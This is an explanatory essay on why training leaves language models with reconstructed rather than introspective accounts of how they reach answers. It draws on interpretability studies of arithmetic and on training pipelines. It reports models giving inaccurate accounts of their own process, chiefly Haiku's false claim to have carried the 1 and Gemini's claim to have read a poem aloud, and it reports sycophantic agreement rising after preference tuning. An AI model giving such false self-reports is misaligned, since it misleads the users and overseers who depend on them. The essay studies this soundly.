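# Why next-token training gives language models reconstructed, not introspective, accounts of how they reach their answers

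## What would it take for a model to observe its own processing?

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People often ask chatbots how they reached an answer. The reply is usually fluent and similar to what a person would say about the same task, even in cases where researchers looked inside the network and found a different calculation. A statement about how the model arrived at an output is a *process explanation*, which differs from a defence of the output. For example, the equation 3 × 1,157 = 3,471 proves that 3,471 is divisible by 3, but it doesn't show how anyone reached that conclusion.

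### Networks and their training

The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In each run, called a *forward pass*, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A sampler outside the network then draws a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what in such a system could count as a single mind, notes that 11 tokens take 11 forward passes through the same parameters.

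Those parameters are the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The *activations* are the numbers that a forward pass computes, and they change with every input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the computation for each token climbs through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write one layer as a sum:

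$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same list after attention has added its output. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each position separately. A *circuit* is a set of these components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

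Training lowers a number called the loss. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the next-token loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If the network gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. The loss depends only on token probabilities. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can learn little from this objective about how a network performs the task, and that training on it can produce elaborate mechanisms.

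Developers then train the network further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, shows the usual order: pretraining (with one follow-up round on selected data and another on longer texts), supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The stages differ in what they score, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) briefly defines the later ones.

- Pretraining scores the probability that the network gives to each next token of existing text.
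- *Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same next-token loss to example responses, each paired with a prompt.
- *Preference optimisation* scores whether preferred responses become more probable relative to rejected ones; direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this straight from pairs of responses, while older methods first train a second model to predict the preferences.
- *Reasoning training* lets the model write out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, and scores whether the final answer is correct, often with a fixed rule that checks it.

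### Reconstructed and introspective explanations

A user can ask a model about facts, its confidence, its dispositions, or the steps it used to compute an answer. These questions are easy to confuse because the replies all come in the same first-person prose.

Confidence concerns how likely an answer is to be right, and a model could estimate this perfectly with no information about how it produced the answer. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before they were trained for the task, and that fine-tuning improved it substantially in all ten models tested. A disposition is a pattern over many occasions, such as a preference for cautious options. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) compares knowledge of this kind to a person's knowing that they are bad at names, which is true whatever is going on in their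 head at the moment. A process explanation describes how a model reached one particular answer, and a model that knew its own habits very well could still get that wrong.

A process explanation is *reconstructed* if the model infers it from general knowledge of how to do such tasks, without using information about its actual computation. For example, a model gives a reconstructed explanation if it adds two numbers another way and then describes carrying the one. An explanation is *introspective* if it is accurate because it causally depends on the internal states or computation it describes.

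*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives an example of reconstruction that a reader can spot without running an experiment. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and under revision reported having read the poem aloud several times, which it has no means of doing before it replies. They conclude that the report most plausibly imitates human accounts of writing. But they allow that another item on the list, the choice of a simple rhyme scheme, might correspond to something real, since the rhymes in the opening lines did influence the later ones.

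A reconstructed explanation can be true, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is introspecting. Suppose two networks both answer "yes" when asked whether 3,471 is divisible by 3, and both explain that they added up the digits. The digits sum to 15, so the method works, and textbooks teach it. Suppose also that the first network has a circuit that does sum digits, while the second uses a patchwork of learned associations between endings, lengths and remainders. If both explanations come from familiarity with textbooks, the first network's is correct and the second's is false, but neither draws on what happened inside the network. Replacing the first network's digit-summing circuit with a different mechanism would leave its explanation unchanged, as long as the textbook knowledge survived.

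The better test in that thought experiment is to change the computation and see whether the explanation changes with it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this requirement grounding, and gives the example of a model that fails it by describing itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is accurate, but the model can produce it without inspecting its own architecture because it learned the phrase in training.

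### How much to ask of introspection

Researchers disagree about what else introspection requires. Under Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and some causal process links the two. They accept a case in which a model writes some text, notices that it is tame or wild, and correctly infers that its sampling temperature is low or high. This meets the causal requirement because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report.

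Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this counts too much as introspection. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but nobody would call that introspection. Song and colleagues also reran the temperature task on four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always called its temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it from the same text.

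This is a good argument against the lightweight definition. It is weaker as evidence about models' access to their activations, because the temperature is a sampler setting that the network never receives as input. A later forward pass could infer the temperature only from the text.

The thermometer case lacks *privileged access*, which is information about a model that the model itself can use and that an outside observer with the same text and data cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that needs the same amount of computation or less and is open to a third party without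 special knowledge. The process need not be infallible. A model would qualify if it could read off a fact about itself that an outsider could establish only with a computationally intensive analysis of the activations.

Barez and colleagues treat privileged access as a hypothesis with evidence on both sides, possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls the results mixed. One difficulty is that whether access counts as privileged depends on the outside observer. Someone limited to a single conversation may be unable to work out how heavily a model weighs price against location when choosing a flat, but someone who can collect thousands of its choices can estimate the weighting with ordinary statistics.

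*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts privileged access as a necessary condition for introspection and adds a second one. The model's report must also rest on second-order computation, meaning that it comes from a representation of the model's own task-related states, with content such as "my answer was produced by guessing". The paper adds this condition because a network uses its hidden activations for everything it does. A model that classifies a film review as hostile uses its own internal representation of the review's tone, and no one takes this as a sign that it introspects about tone.

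They explain the difference by a comparison with computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by fetching two numbers and multiplying them. Some programming languages also support reflection, which lets a program obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. It might list its current variables and their types, then choose its next operation based on that list. Transformers always use their activations in the ordinary way. The second condition is that they also represent them in the reflective way.

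Accurate reports cannot settle whether a model observes its own processing. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a hidden state passes a threshold. If tampering usually enlarges the state, the rule will detect tampering reliably, through a direct causal path, and its output will match that of a system that really monitors itself. In self-simulation, a model asked what it *would* answer simply computes the answer and reads off the property in question. An outside observer may be unable to do the same, so the access is privileged, but the model never represents its state as a state. Self-simulation would not explain how the model reached its answer either, since rerunning a calculation gives its result without describing its steps.

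To tell the threshold rule from a monitor, Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the internal feature responds to the whole range of conditions it supposedly represents and whether later processing uses it as information about the model, for example to hedge or correct course. They also suggest checking whether the feature follows the supposed content rather than the cue when only one is present, as with a large hidden state that nobody has tampered with. They concede that none of these checks is a direct test and that philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Their own experiments, in which models often responded to a suggestive prompt as if their activations had been tampered with, test a weaker condition.

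This standard is closer to the functional ones than it first looks, so the dispute is largely about what the evidence supports. Besides accuracy and grounding, Lindsey requires that the state influence the report inside the network, without passing through text the model has already written, and that the report derive from a "metacognitive representation" of the state. That last criterion is very close to second-order computation, and Lindsey says the experiments do not demonstrate it directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same four criteria and argues from interventions on internal components that its results support a functional version of the fourth.

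Philosophers also disagree about how people know their own minds. On one family of views, people have mental states that represent their other mental states. On another, they infer their own mental states in much the same way as they infer other people's, and Comșa and Shanahan's definition belongs with this second family. A defender of the inferential view could say that a model which reconstructs its reasoning is doing what humans do. That may be true, but it does little to help someone decide whether to trust a particular explanation. That person needs the explanation to depend on the computation it describes, which grounding and accuracy would ensure. The second-order condition matters when circumstances change, because a report triggered by a cue becomes wrong once the cue no longer accompanies the fact.

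### What a later token can draw on

A model writes its explanation after its answer, in separate forward passes. Whether the explanation can be introspective therefore depends on what information from the earlier passes the later ones can access.

While a model writes its explanation, it still has access to many of the activations from when it produced the answer. At every layer, attention computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and the system stores both. The key works as an index entry and the value carries the content. nostalgebraist's post *information flow in transformers* describes the store as a series of memory blocks, one per layer, with one cell per token. To process a new token, the network goes through the blocks in order, writing to that token's cell in each block and reading from the cells of all earlier tokens.

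The order matters, though. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, state the restriction exactly: the computation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ can read from earlier tokens only the states

$$\{(t', \ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

If a 40-layer network computes an intermediate result at layer 30, only layers 31 to 40 can read that result during the explanation, which leaves ten layers to turn it into words. A result from layer 10 would leave thirty. The top layer's output never enters the store. It determines the probabilities for the next token, and only the token drawn from them returns to the bottom of the stack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most about 17 bits, while the top layer's output contains thousands of numbers. Wang and colleagues built transformers that feed the whole top-layer state back in, which removes this bottleneck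 from the standard design.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent Introspection* that a model's reports can depend on stored activations. They added a vector representing a concept to the middle layers of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while it processed the first turn of a prewritten conversation. Then they removed the vector and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. With a prompt explaining how a model could detect an injection, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The words were identical in both cases, so information about the injection must have reached the answer through the stored keys and values.

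The other resource is earlier text, which is available to any reader. As nostalgebraist explains, a transformer performs the same computation when it processes a finished transcript as when it generated that transcript token by token, because training in parallel relies on this equivalence. A model given its own complete, unaltered conversation in the same form therefore recomputes the activations that accompanied its answer, while a different model computes different ones.

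This kind of access still doesn't give the model a record of its steps. Each component adds its output to a running total, and a later attention head reads a projection of that total. Outputs written in different directions remain partly separable, but they aren't labeled with the component that produced them, and a head picks up only what training has shaped it to pick up.

A model has even less access to its weights. The set that Wang and colleagues define contains only activations. A forward pass multiplies activations by weights, but it has no operation that retrieves a weight for the model to examine. *Imprint Reader* (2026) describes how researchers who want to read weights as data train separate networks that take them as input. A model may hold true beliefs about its own weights, learned from text about transformers or from fine-tuning, but an introspective account of a circuit would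 have to start from the traces that the circuit leaves in the activations whenever it runs.

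## What does a model say when asked how it added two numbers?

Two-digit addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have both a fairly detailed picture of how a chatbot calculates the answer and the chatbot's own description of how it did so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36+59 in one word, and it replied 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3+5+1=9). Schools teach this method, but the network had reached 95 another way.

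### Tracing a sum through the network

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a calculation in terms of neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It consists of *features*, units that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. Most features are inactive on any given token. In the largest substitute for Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features are active on an average token.

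For each prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. The direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers can work backwards from the output token to find what contributed to it and by how much. They call the result an *attribution graph*, then prune its weaker parts and group similar features by hand.

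The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### The routes to 95

For arithmetic, the researchers also ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. The graph for 36+59 has paths that run in parallel:

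- On the rough-size path, features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That one feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "lookup table" feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

The paths then combine, and 95 gets the most support because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Ameisen and colleagues also found a third path, with a precision between those of the other two. The tens digit comes from the estimate, which is already in the nineties, and no step in the graph carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column.

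The lookup step may seem redundant, but the architecture requires something like it. Each number makes its own contribution to a feature's input, say $u(x)$ for the left number and $v(y)$ for the right, and the contributions add. It follows that

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

If a feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore can't compute a general "sum is 5" feature from two digits in one step. It has to detect particular pairs and then pool those that share a sum.

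Suppressing features in the real model mostly supported the graph. Without the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9+9 does. Without those for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The answer of 98 also doesn't rule out carrying, because carrying gives 98 for 39+59. Better evidence against carrying is that the suppression shut down the whole last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, including the feature for sums near 92. If the tens digit had depended on a 1 carried over from the ones, removing the sum of the ones should have disturbed it.

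The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

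### Where the account and the circuit part ways

Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the conversational setting had led the model to add the way schools teach. They computed the graph for the longer dialogue, again working backwards from 95, and found the same input, addition, lookup and sum features as in the bare sum, so the model had not switched methods.

Haiku's account is partly right. The lookup feature works like a memorised one-digit sum, which many people also use, so "6+9=15" is a reasonable description of it. But the account wrongly includes carrying and adding the tens separately, and it omits the estimate. An account based only on how people add would contain the same mixture of right and wrong, since every sensible method has to deal with the 6 and the 9.

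*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* argues that the model has a skill without "metacognitive" insight into it. The model learns to explain by simulating the explanations in its training data, which is a different process from the weight adjustments that produce its circuits for adding. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says more cautiously that the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method "may reflect" this difference.

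The caution is appropriate because the graph shows how the network produced the number 95 but doesn't trace the words "carried the 1". We can only infer their origin from what the training loss rewards. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that when a self-explanation omits a cause, we can't tell from the text whether the forward passes that produced it never used the features responsible or used them without naming them. Some of Haiku's addition features may therefore have influenced its wording. But an introspective explanation has to be accurate, so the carrying account doesn't qualify even if they did.

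### How much one exchange can support

Lindsey and colleagues present one short exchange and do not report how often the result holds across different sums or ways of asking. The model is now more than two years old. They say that they got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes and capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

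The existence of the rough-size and last-digit paths is well supported, because suppressing features in the real model had roughly the predicted effects. The absence of carrying is harder to establish with an incomplete tool. The substitute for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the graphs don't show why attention moves information where it does. A weak carrying mechanism could have run alongside these paths without appearing in the graph. Even then, Haiku's account would be misleading, since it presents carrying as the whole method.

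### Other models and other methods

Studies of other models using other tools have also found methods that no school teaches. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models, including Llama 3 at two sizes. They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different sum and measured the effect on the answer. The circuit they found this way accounted for 96% of performance on average across the four basic operations. In the circuit's later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to do the arithmetic, and 91% of them matched a simple rule. For example, when the model computes 226−68, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Many such rules overlap on 158, and none computes it alone. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

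Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the activations for a number $a$ approximately follow a line combined with several circles, a shape they call a generalised helix:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

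The model adds by combining rotations, like moving the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, the number 36 sits six tenths of the way round and 59 sits nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which points to 5. The same procedure on the circle with period 100 points to 95. A person would write down the full turn on the small circle as a carried 1, but it doesn't change the final position on that circle. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token, and the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum. Later layers convert it into an answer.

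Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses this shape by replacing the real activations with the fitted helix. This restored most of the model's preference for the right answer, which scored 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the real activations and 6.13 with a generic compression of them. The helix did worse than the generic compression on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it is not a complete account of how these models represent numbers.

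This may not be a different method from the bag of heuristics. Ameisen and colleagues think their findings broadly agree with both papers. Haiku's features resemble the heuristics, and they also look like high- and low-precision versions of the clock. A few, such as the one for sums that start with 9, don't fit a description in terms of circles.

In an odder example, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 8+6=14 and converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle in which it represents the months. It does the addition with 28 neurons in layer 18, which it also uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from the August question into an unrelated addition problem,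 the model tended to answer 14. Across such transfers it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The evidence is weaker on exactly how the neurons represent the sum. To change the answer by moving the number along its circles, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size. Goodfire, the company behind much of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

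The pattern extends beyond addition. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that models judge which of two quantities is larger by using separate rules of thumb for the numbers and the units.

### The search for a carried 1

Some evidence suggests that models add in a way closer to school arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token, and concludes that models use more than heuristics. A network that adds digit by digit has to handle carries, so several research groups have looked for the carry inside models.

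*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside networks, tested whether a Llama model has a "carry the one" variable. Swapping activations between sums with and without a carry seemed to reveal one in the middle layers. The result did not hold when the replacement activations came from random sums whose answers had nothing to do with the carry. The first swaps had probably moved something that was only correlated with the carry in the first set of examples.

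A model's errors also give clues to how it adds. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) interprets a digit that is one too low as a lost carry and a digit that is one too high as a spurious carry. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) treats each difficult carry in a long sum as an independent chance of error. With $n$ such carries and an error probability $p$ at each, the chance of a correct answer is $(1-p)^n$, which fits many models' mistakes, though not all. But these mistakes don't show that a model carries, because an estimate that lands just on the wrong side of a boundary would produce the same off-by-one digit.

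*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports the most direct test on a recent model. Dalton trained simple classifiers on the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and could recover the carries from them. He then tried to change the carries by swapping activations between pairs of sums, chosen so that flipping one carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Swapping whole activations never gave the predicted answer. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap gave it for 1.6% of 64 pairs in the model after supervised fine-tuning, and for 12.5% after all its training.

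Information about carries is therefore present in Olmo, but nobody has shown that the model uses it to add. Dalton notes that the failed interventions could also mean that he intervened in the wrong places or that the carry has a more complicated form. If Olmo reported carrying the 1, this evidence would not settle whether the report was true. The case against such a report is much stronger for Haiku, because researchers have traced the alternative method it uses.

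### Comparing descriptions with hidden steps

Two studies from 2026 come close to repeating the Haiku comparison under controlled conditions. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* builds a task that requires a hidden step, so there is no need to trace a circuit. The model gets one table that assigns numbers to Greek letters and another that assigns colours to numbers. Given two letters, it has to look up both numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and name the colour for the difference. The instructions never mention subtraction, and both tables change with every example, so memorising entries doesn't help.

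The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer tasks of this kind in a single forward pass. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, the models generally gave incorrect reasons. In a version where the hidden step was addition, a model often named the correct rule, but it had guessed addition about as often before this training. Researchers therefore need to compare a correct account with what the model would have guessed without the training.

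The study is limited by its small models and narrow training. Long training on chess, one of the other tasks, damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess. The study also infers the hidden step from the design of the task rather than observing it in the network.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined models' internals, though they studied preferences rather than arithmetic. They trained models to choose products for fictional characters, each with hidden weights on attributes such as price and noise, and then asked the models to state the weights. The models chose well, but only some reported the weights accurately. For 32 pairs of these models, they measured how much each trained component mattered for choosing and for reporting. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both the accurate and inaccurate models. Choosing also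 depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but it depended most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The similarity between the patterns of importance for choosing and reporting averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

The Haiku case lacks this measurement. For addition, it would compare the features that produce 95 with those that produce the words about carrying. Low overlap would support the diagnosis that explaining and calculating are separate skills, while high overlap would suggest that the explanation draws on the real calculation but misdescribes it.

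### A justification or a report

One could object that this holds the model to the wrong standard. Choi (2026) argues in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that make sense of the answer, not a chain of activations, and that a model can supply those reasons. People don't explain their own remarks by describing their neurons either.

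In many conversations, the carrying method is a fair answer. A child who asks how to add 36 and 59 wants a method that works and that they can repeat, and carrying is more useful to them than combining an estimate near 92 with a table of last digits. It is also a fair answer for someone who only wants to check the result. Wording it as "you can add the ones and carry the 1" would be fairer still, because that doesn't describe what the model did.

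The objection fails for Haiku's actual reply, because a process can be described without describing neurons. A person who adds 36 and 59 in their head might carry the 1, or might add 60 and take away 1. Either description would justify the answer, but only one would be true of what the person did. Haiku's method can also be described in ordinary terms. It estimated the sum at about 92 and combined that with a last digit of 5. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it replied in the past tense that it had carried the 1, which is false as a report of the process.

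The same words could also be true if a model writes out the columns before answering, because the carrying then takes place in the text, where the model can use it to produce later tokens. Dalton found that blocking Olmo's attention to its written statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to random statements of the same kind. Haiku had answered in one word, so its explanation had no written working to describe.

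The difference between a justification and a report matters most when something goes wrong. Someone who believed Haiku's account would expect a fault in the ones column to lose the carry and give 85, but disturbing the last-digit features produced 98 and 91. In the months task, errors occur naturally. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gets every question right when the sum is 12 or less, but only 36.3% over a range of sums up to 96. Feucht and colleagues examined questions the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, and found that in 63% of their interventions it had computed the correct sum, here 30, but then failed to convert it to a month. An explanation that counted forward through the calendar would justify the answer June, but anyone who relied on it to fix the model would look for the fault in a step the model never performs.

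## Why does training not tie explanations to the computation behind an answer?

Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 comes from one short exchange, but a general argument predicts that models will make claims like it. The argument looks at what each stage of training scores:

1. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning score an explanation by the probabilities that the network gives to the tokens of an existing text.
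2. A person or another model wrote that text, so any method it describes is the writer's method, or one the writer thought suitable.
3. Preference optimisation and reasoning training use labels or rewards that come from a person, another model or a fixed rule. None of these examines the activations that led to the answer.
4. So if a false explanation is more common in the texts than the true one, or more pleasing to the grader, training favours the false one.

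*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) makes a similar argument about sentences such as "I am in pain" and "I want a glass of water". Pretraining text contains many reports of pain and thirst, as well as conversations and papers about whether AI could be conscious. A model can learn to write such sentences from this text alone, and human raters may then encourage or discourage them. The sentences are confounded as evidence because the model could write them whether or not it had the state they describe. Comșa and Shanahan similarly treat Gemini's account of writing its poem as a kind of role play.

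### What the loss measures

The next-token loss $L$ is the sum of $-\log p_t$ over a text, where $p_t$ is the probability the network assigned to the actual next token at position $t$. It has no term for the network's activations or circuits, or for whether a sentence is true.

Training does act on the inside of the network, though. To adjust a weight $w$, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in $w$ would alter the loss, and this calculation runs back through the layers. The result is

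$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\sum_t \frac{1}{p_t}\,\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial w}$$

Each term measures how $w$ affects the probability of a token. On a text that contains "36+59=95", training strengthens whatever helps predict the 95. If a pupil explains the sum in another text, training strengthens whatever helps predict the word "carried". No term compares the circuit that predicts 95 with the method the pupil describes.

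A small example with invented figures shows what this does to a true report. Suppose that 90% of the texts that explain a two-digit sum describe carrying, and 10% describe rounding one number and correcting afterwards. Suppose also that the network adds by parallel paths, as Haiku does, and that no text describes this method. If we treat each kind of explanation as a single outcome, with share $q_i$ in the texts and probability $p_i$ in the model, the average loss is

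$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. A model that matches the texts pays

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}$$

A second model nearly always tells the truth. It gives 98% to the parallel method, 1.8% to carrying and 0.2% to rounding, so it pays

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.018 + 0.1 \ln 0.002) \approx 4.24 \text{ nats}$$

Giving probability to the true report raises this model's loss by 3.91 nats per explanation. More generally, if a model gives a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability to an explanation missing from the texts, and divides the rest in the right proportions, its loss rises by $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. If it gave the true report only 1% of the time, its loss would rise by just 0.01 nats, but the loss would still be lowest with no true reports.

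The calculation does not depend on whether the network actually uses the parallel method. If the network added by carrying, the model that matches the texts would still have a loss of 0.33 nats, and its explanations would be true nine times out of ten.

A model learns to write differently in different contexts, so it might learn to explain a schoolchild's answers one way and an AI system's another, but only if somebody had first written true explanations of how AI systems reach their answers. Writing these is difficult. Lindsey and colleagues needed a substitute network and a series of interventions to find out how Haiku adds. Most sentences in the training text that begin with "I" are about a person, who knows nothing about the network that will later learn to predict those sentences.

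### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose two networks, A and B, give identical probabilities to every next token after every text. A adds numbers by carrying, while B combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so the two networks have equal loss on any data.

The two networks also give the same explanations, equally often. As with the earlier pair that tested divisibility by 3, an explanation detailed enough to distinguish the methods can be true of at most one network. An explanation that describes rounding is false of both. "I added the numbers" is true of both, but it doesn't explain how they added them.

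The same reasoning covers the later stages of training. If a grader gives the score $R(y)$ to a text $y$, the average score is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,R(y)$$

and this is the same for A and B. The loss in DPO is also a function of the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Even labels made by changing the input and rerunning the model would be identical, because A and B would change their answers in the same way. Such labels could teach a model which parts of the input its answer depends on, but they couldn't tell it which of two circuits with the same dependence it has. For that, the training signal has to come from inside the network, for example from its activations or from interventions on its components.

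No real pair of networks matches this exactly. Different circuits usually make different mistakes, so the loss is lower for the one that predicts the text better. But a network can get better at addition without giving a more accurate account of how it adds.

Training might still produce a network that gives true process explanations, even though the two-network argument proves that the loss doesn't select for them. The starting weights, the architecture and the order of the data also influence which of many networks with equally low loss training produces. It might produce A, for which the usual explanation about carrying is true. It might also produce a network with a mechanism that detects which method ran and describes it. The loss permits such a mechanism as long as its reports agree with the texts, but the reports being true doesn't lower the loss any further. A and B might also respond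 differently to further training despite their equal loss, so they could later behave differently.

If people's explanations come partly from introspection, the easiest way for a model to imitate them may be to introspect too. This could work for tasks that a model and a person do in the same way. For addition, though, a model that examined Haiku's circuit and reported what it found would be worse at predicting what people write.

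### Who writes and grades the explanations

During supervised fine-tuning, the example responses increasingly come from other models. *Olmo 3* used about 2.27 million examples for its 7B reasoning model. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, wrote many of the math and code solutions, including the reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers for chat and safety. The developers checked code against test cases and removed responses that were incomplete or very repetitive, or that mentioned other model developers.

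These checks apply to the text and the correctness of the answer. Even if an explanation that passes them accurately describes how QwQ-32B solved the problem, Olmo is learning to repeat a report about a different network. Explanations written by human annotators have the same problem, since an annotator who writes "I carried the 1" can only describe how a person adds.

The same collection contains 290 prompts about Olmo's identity, and before training the 32B model, the developers also removed responses in which a model gave a different identity. They could correct what the model said about its identity because they knew which model they were training, but they had no comparable knowledge of how it would add numbers.

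For preference optimisation, Olmo's developers paired a response from Qwen3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B for each of 200,000 prompts, and labelled the larger model's response as preferred. Nobody compared the responses, so each label records only which model wrote the text. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 pipeline that used 125,000 pairs of this kind and another 125,000 in which a GPT model judged the responses.

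A judge like this can check whether an explanation is clear and its arithmetic is right, but not whether Olmo carried the 1. It would probably choose an explanation that uses the school method over one that combines an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5, because the school method is easier to follow and can be checked on paper.

The sycophancy paper also found that Olmo-3-7B's rate of undue agreement with the user more than doubled after preference optimisation and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The rate was higher after training only on the pairs from a large and a small model than after training only on the judged pairs. This matters here because users often suggest how a model reached its answer. A model that agrees more readily will presumably be more likely to confirm that it carried the 1 when a user asks whether it did.

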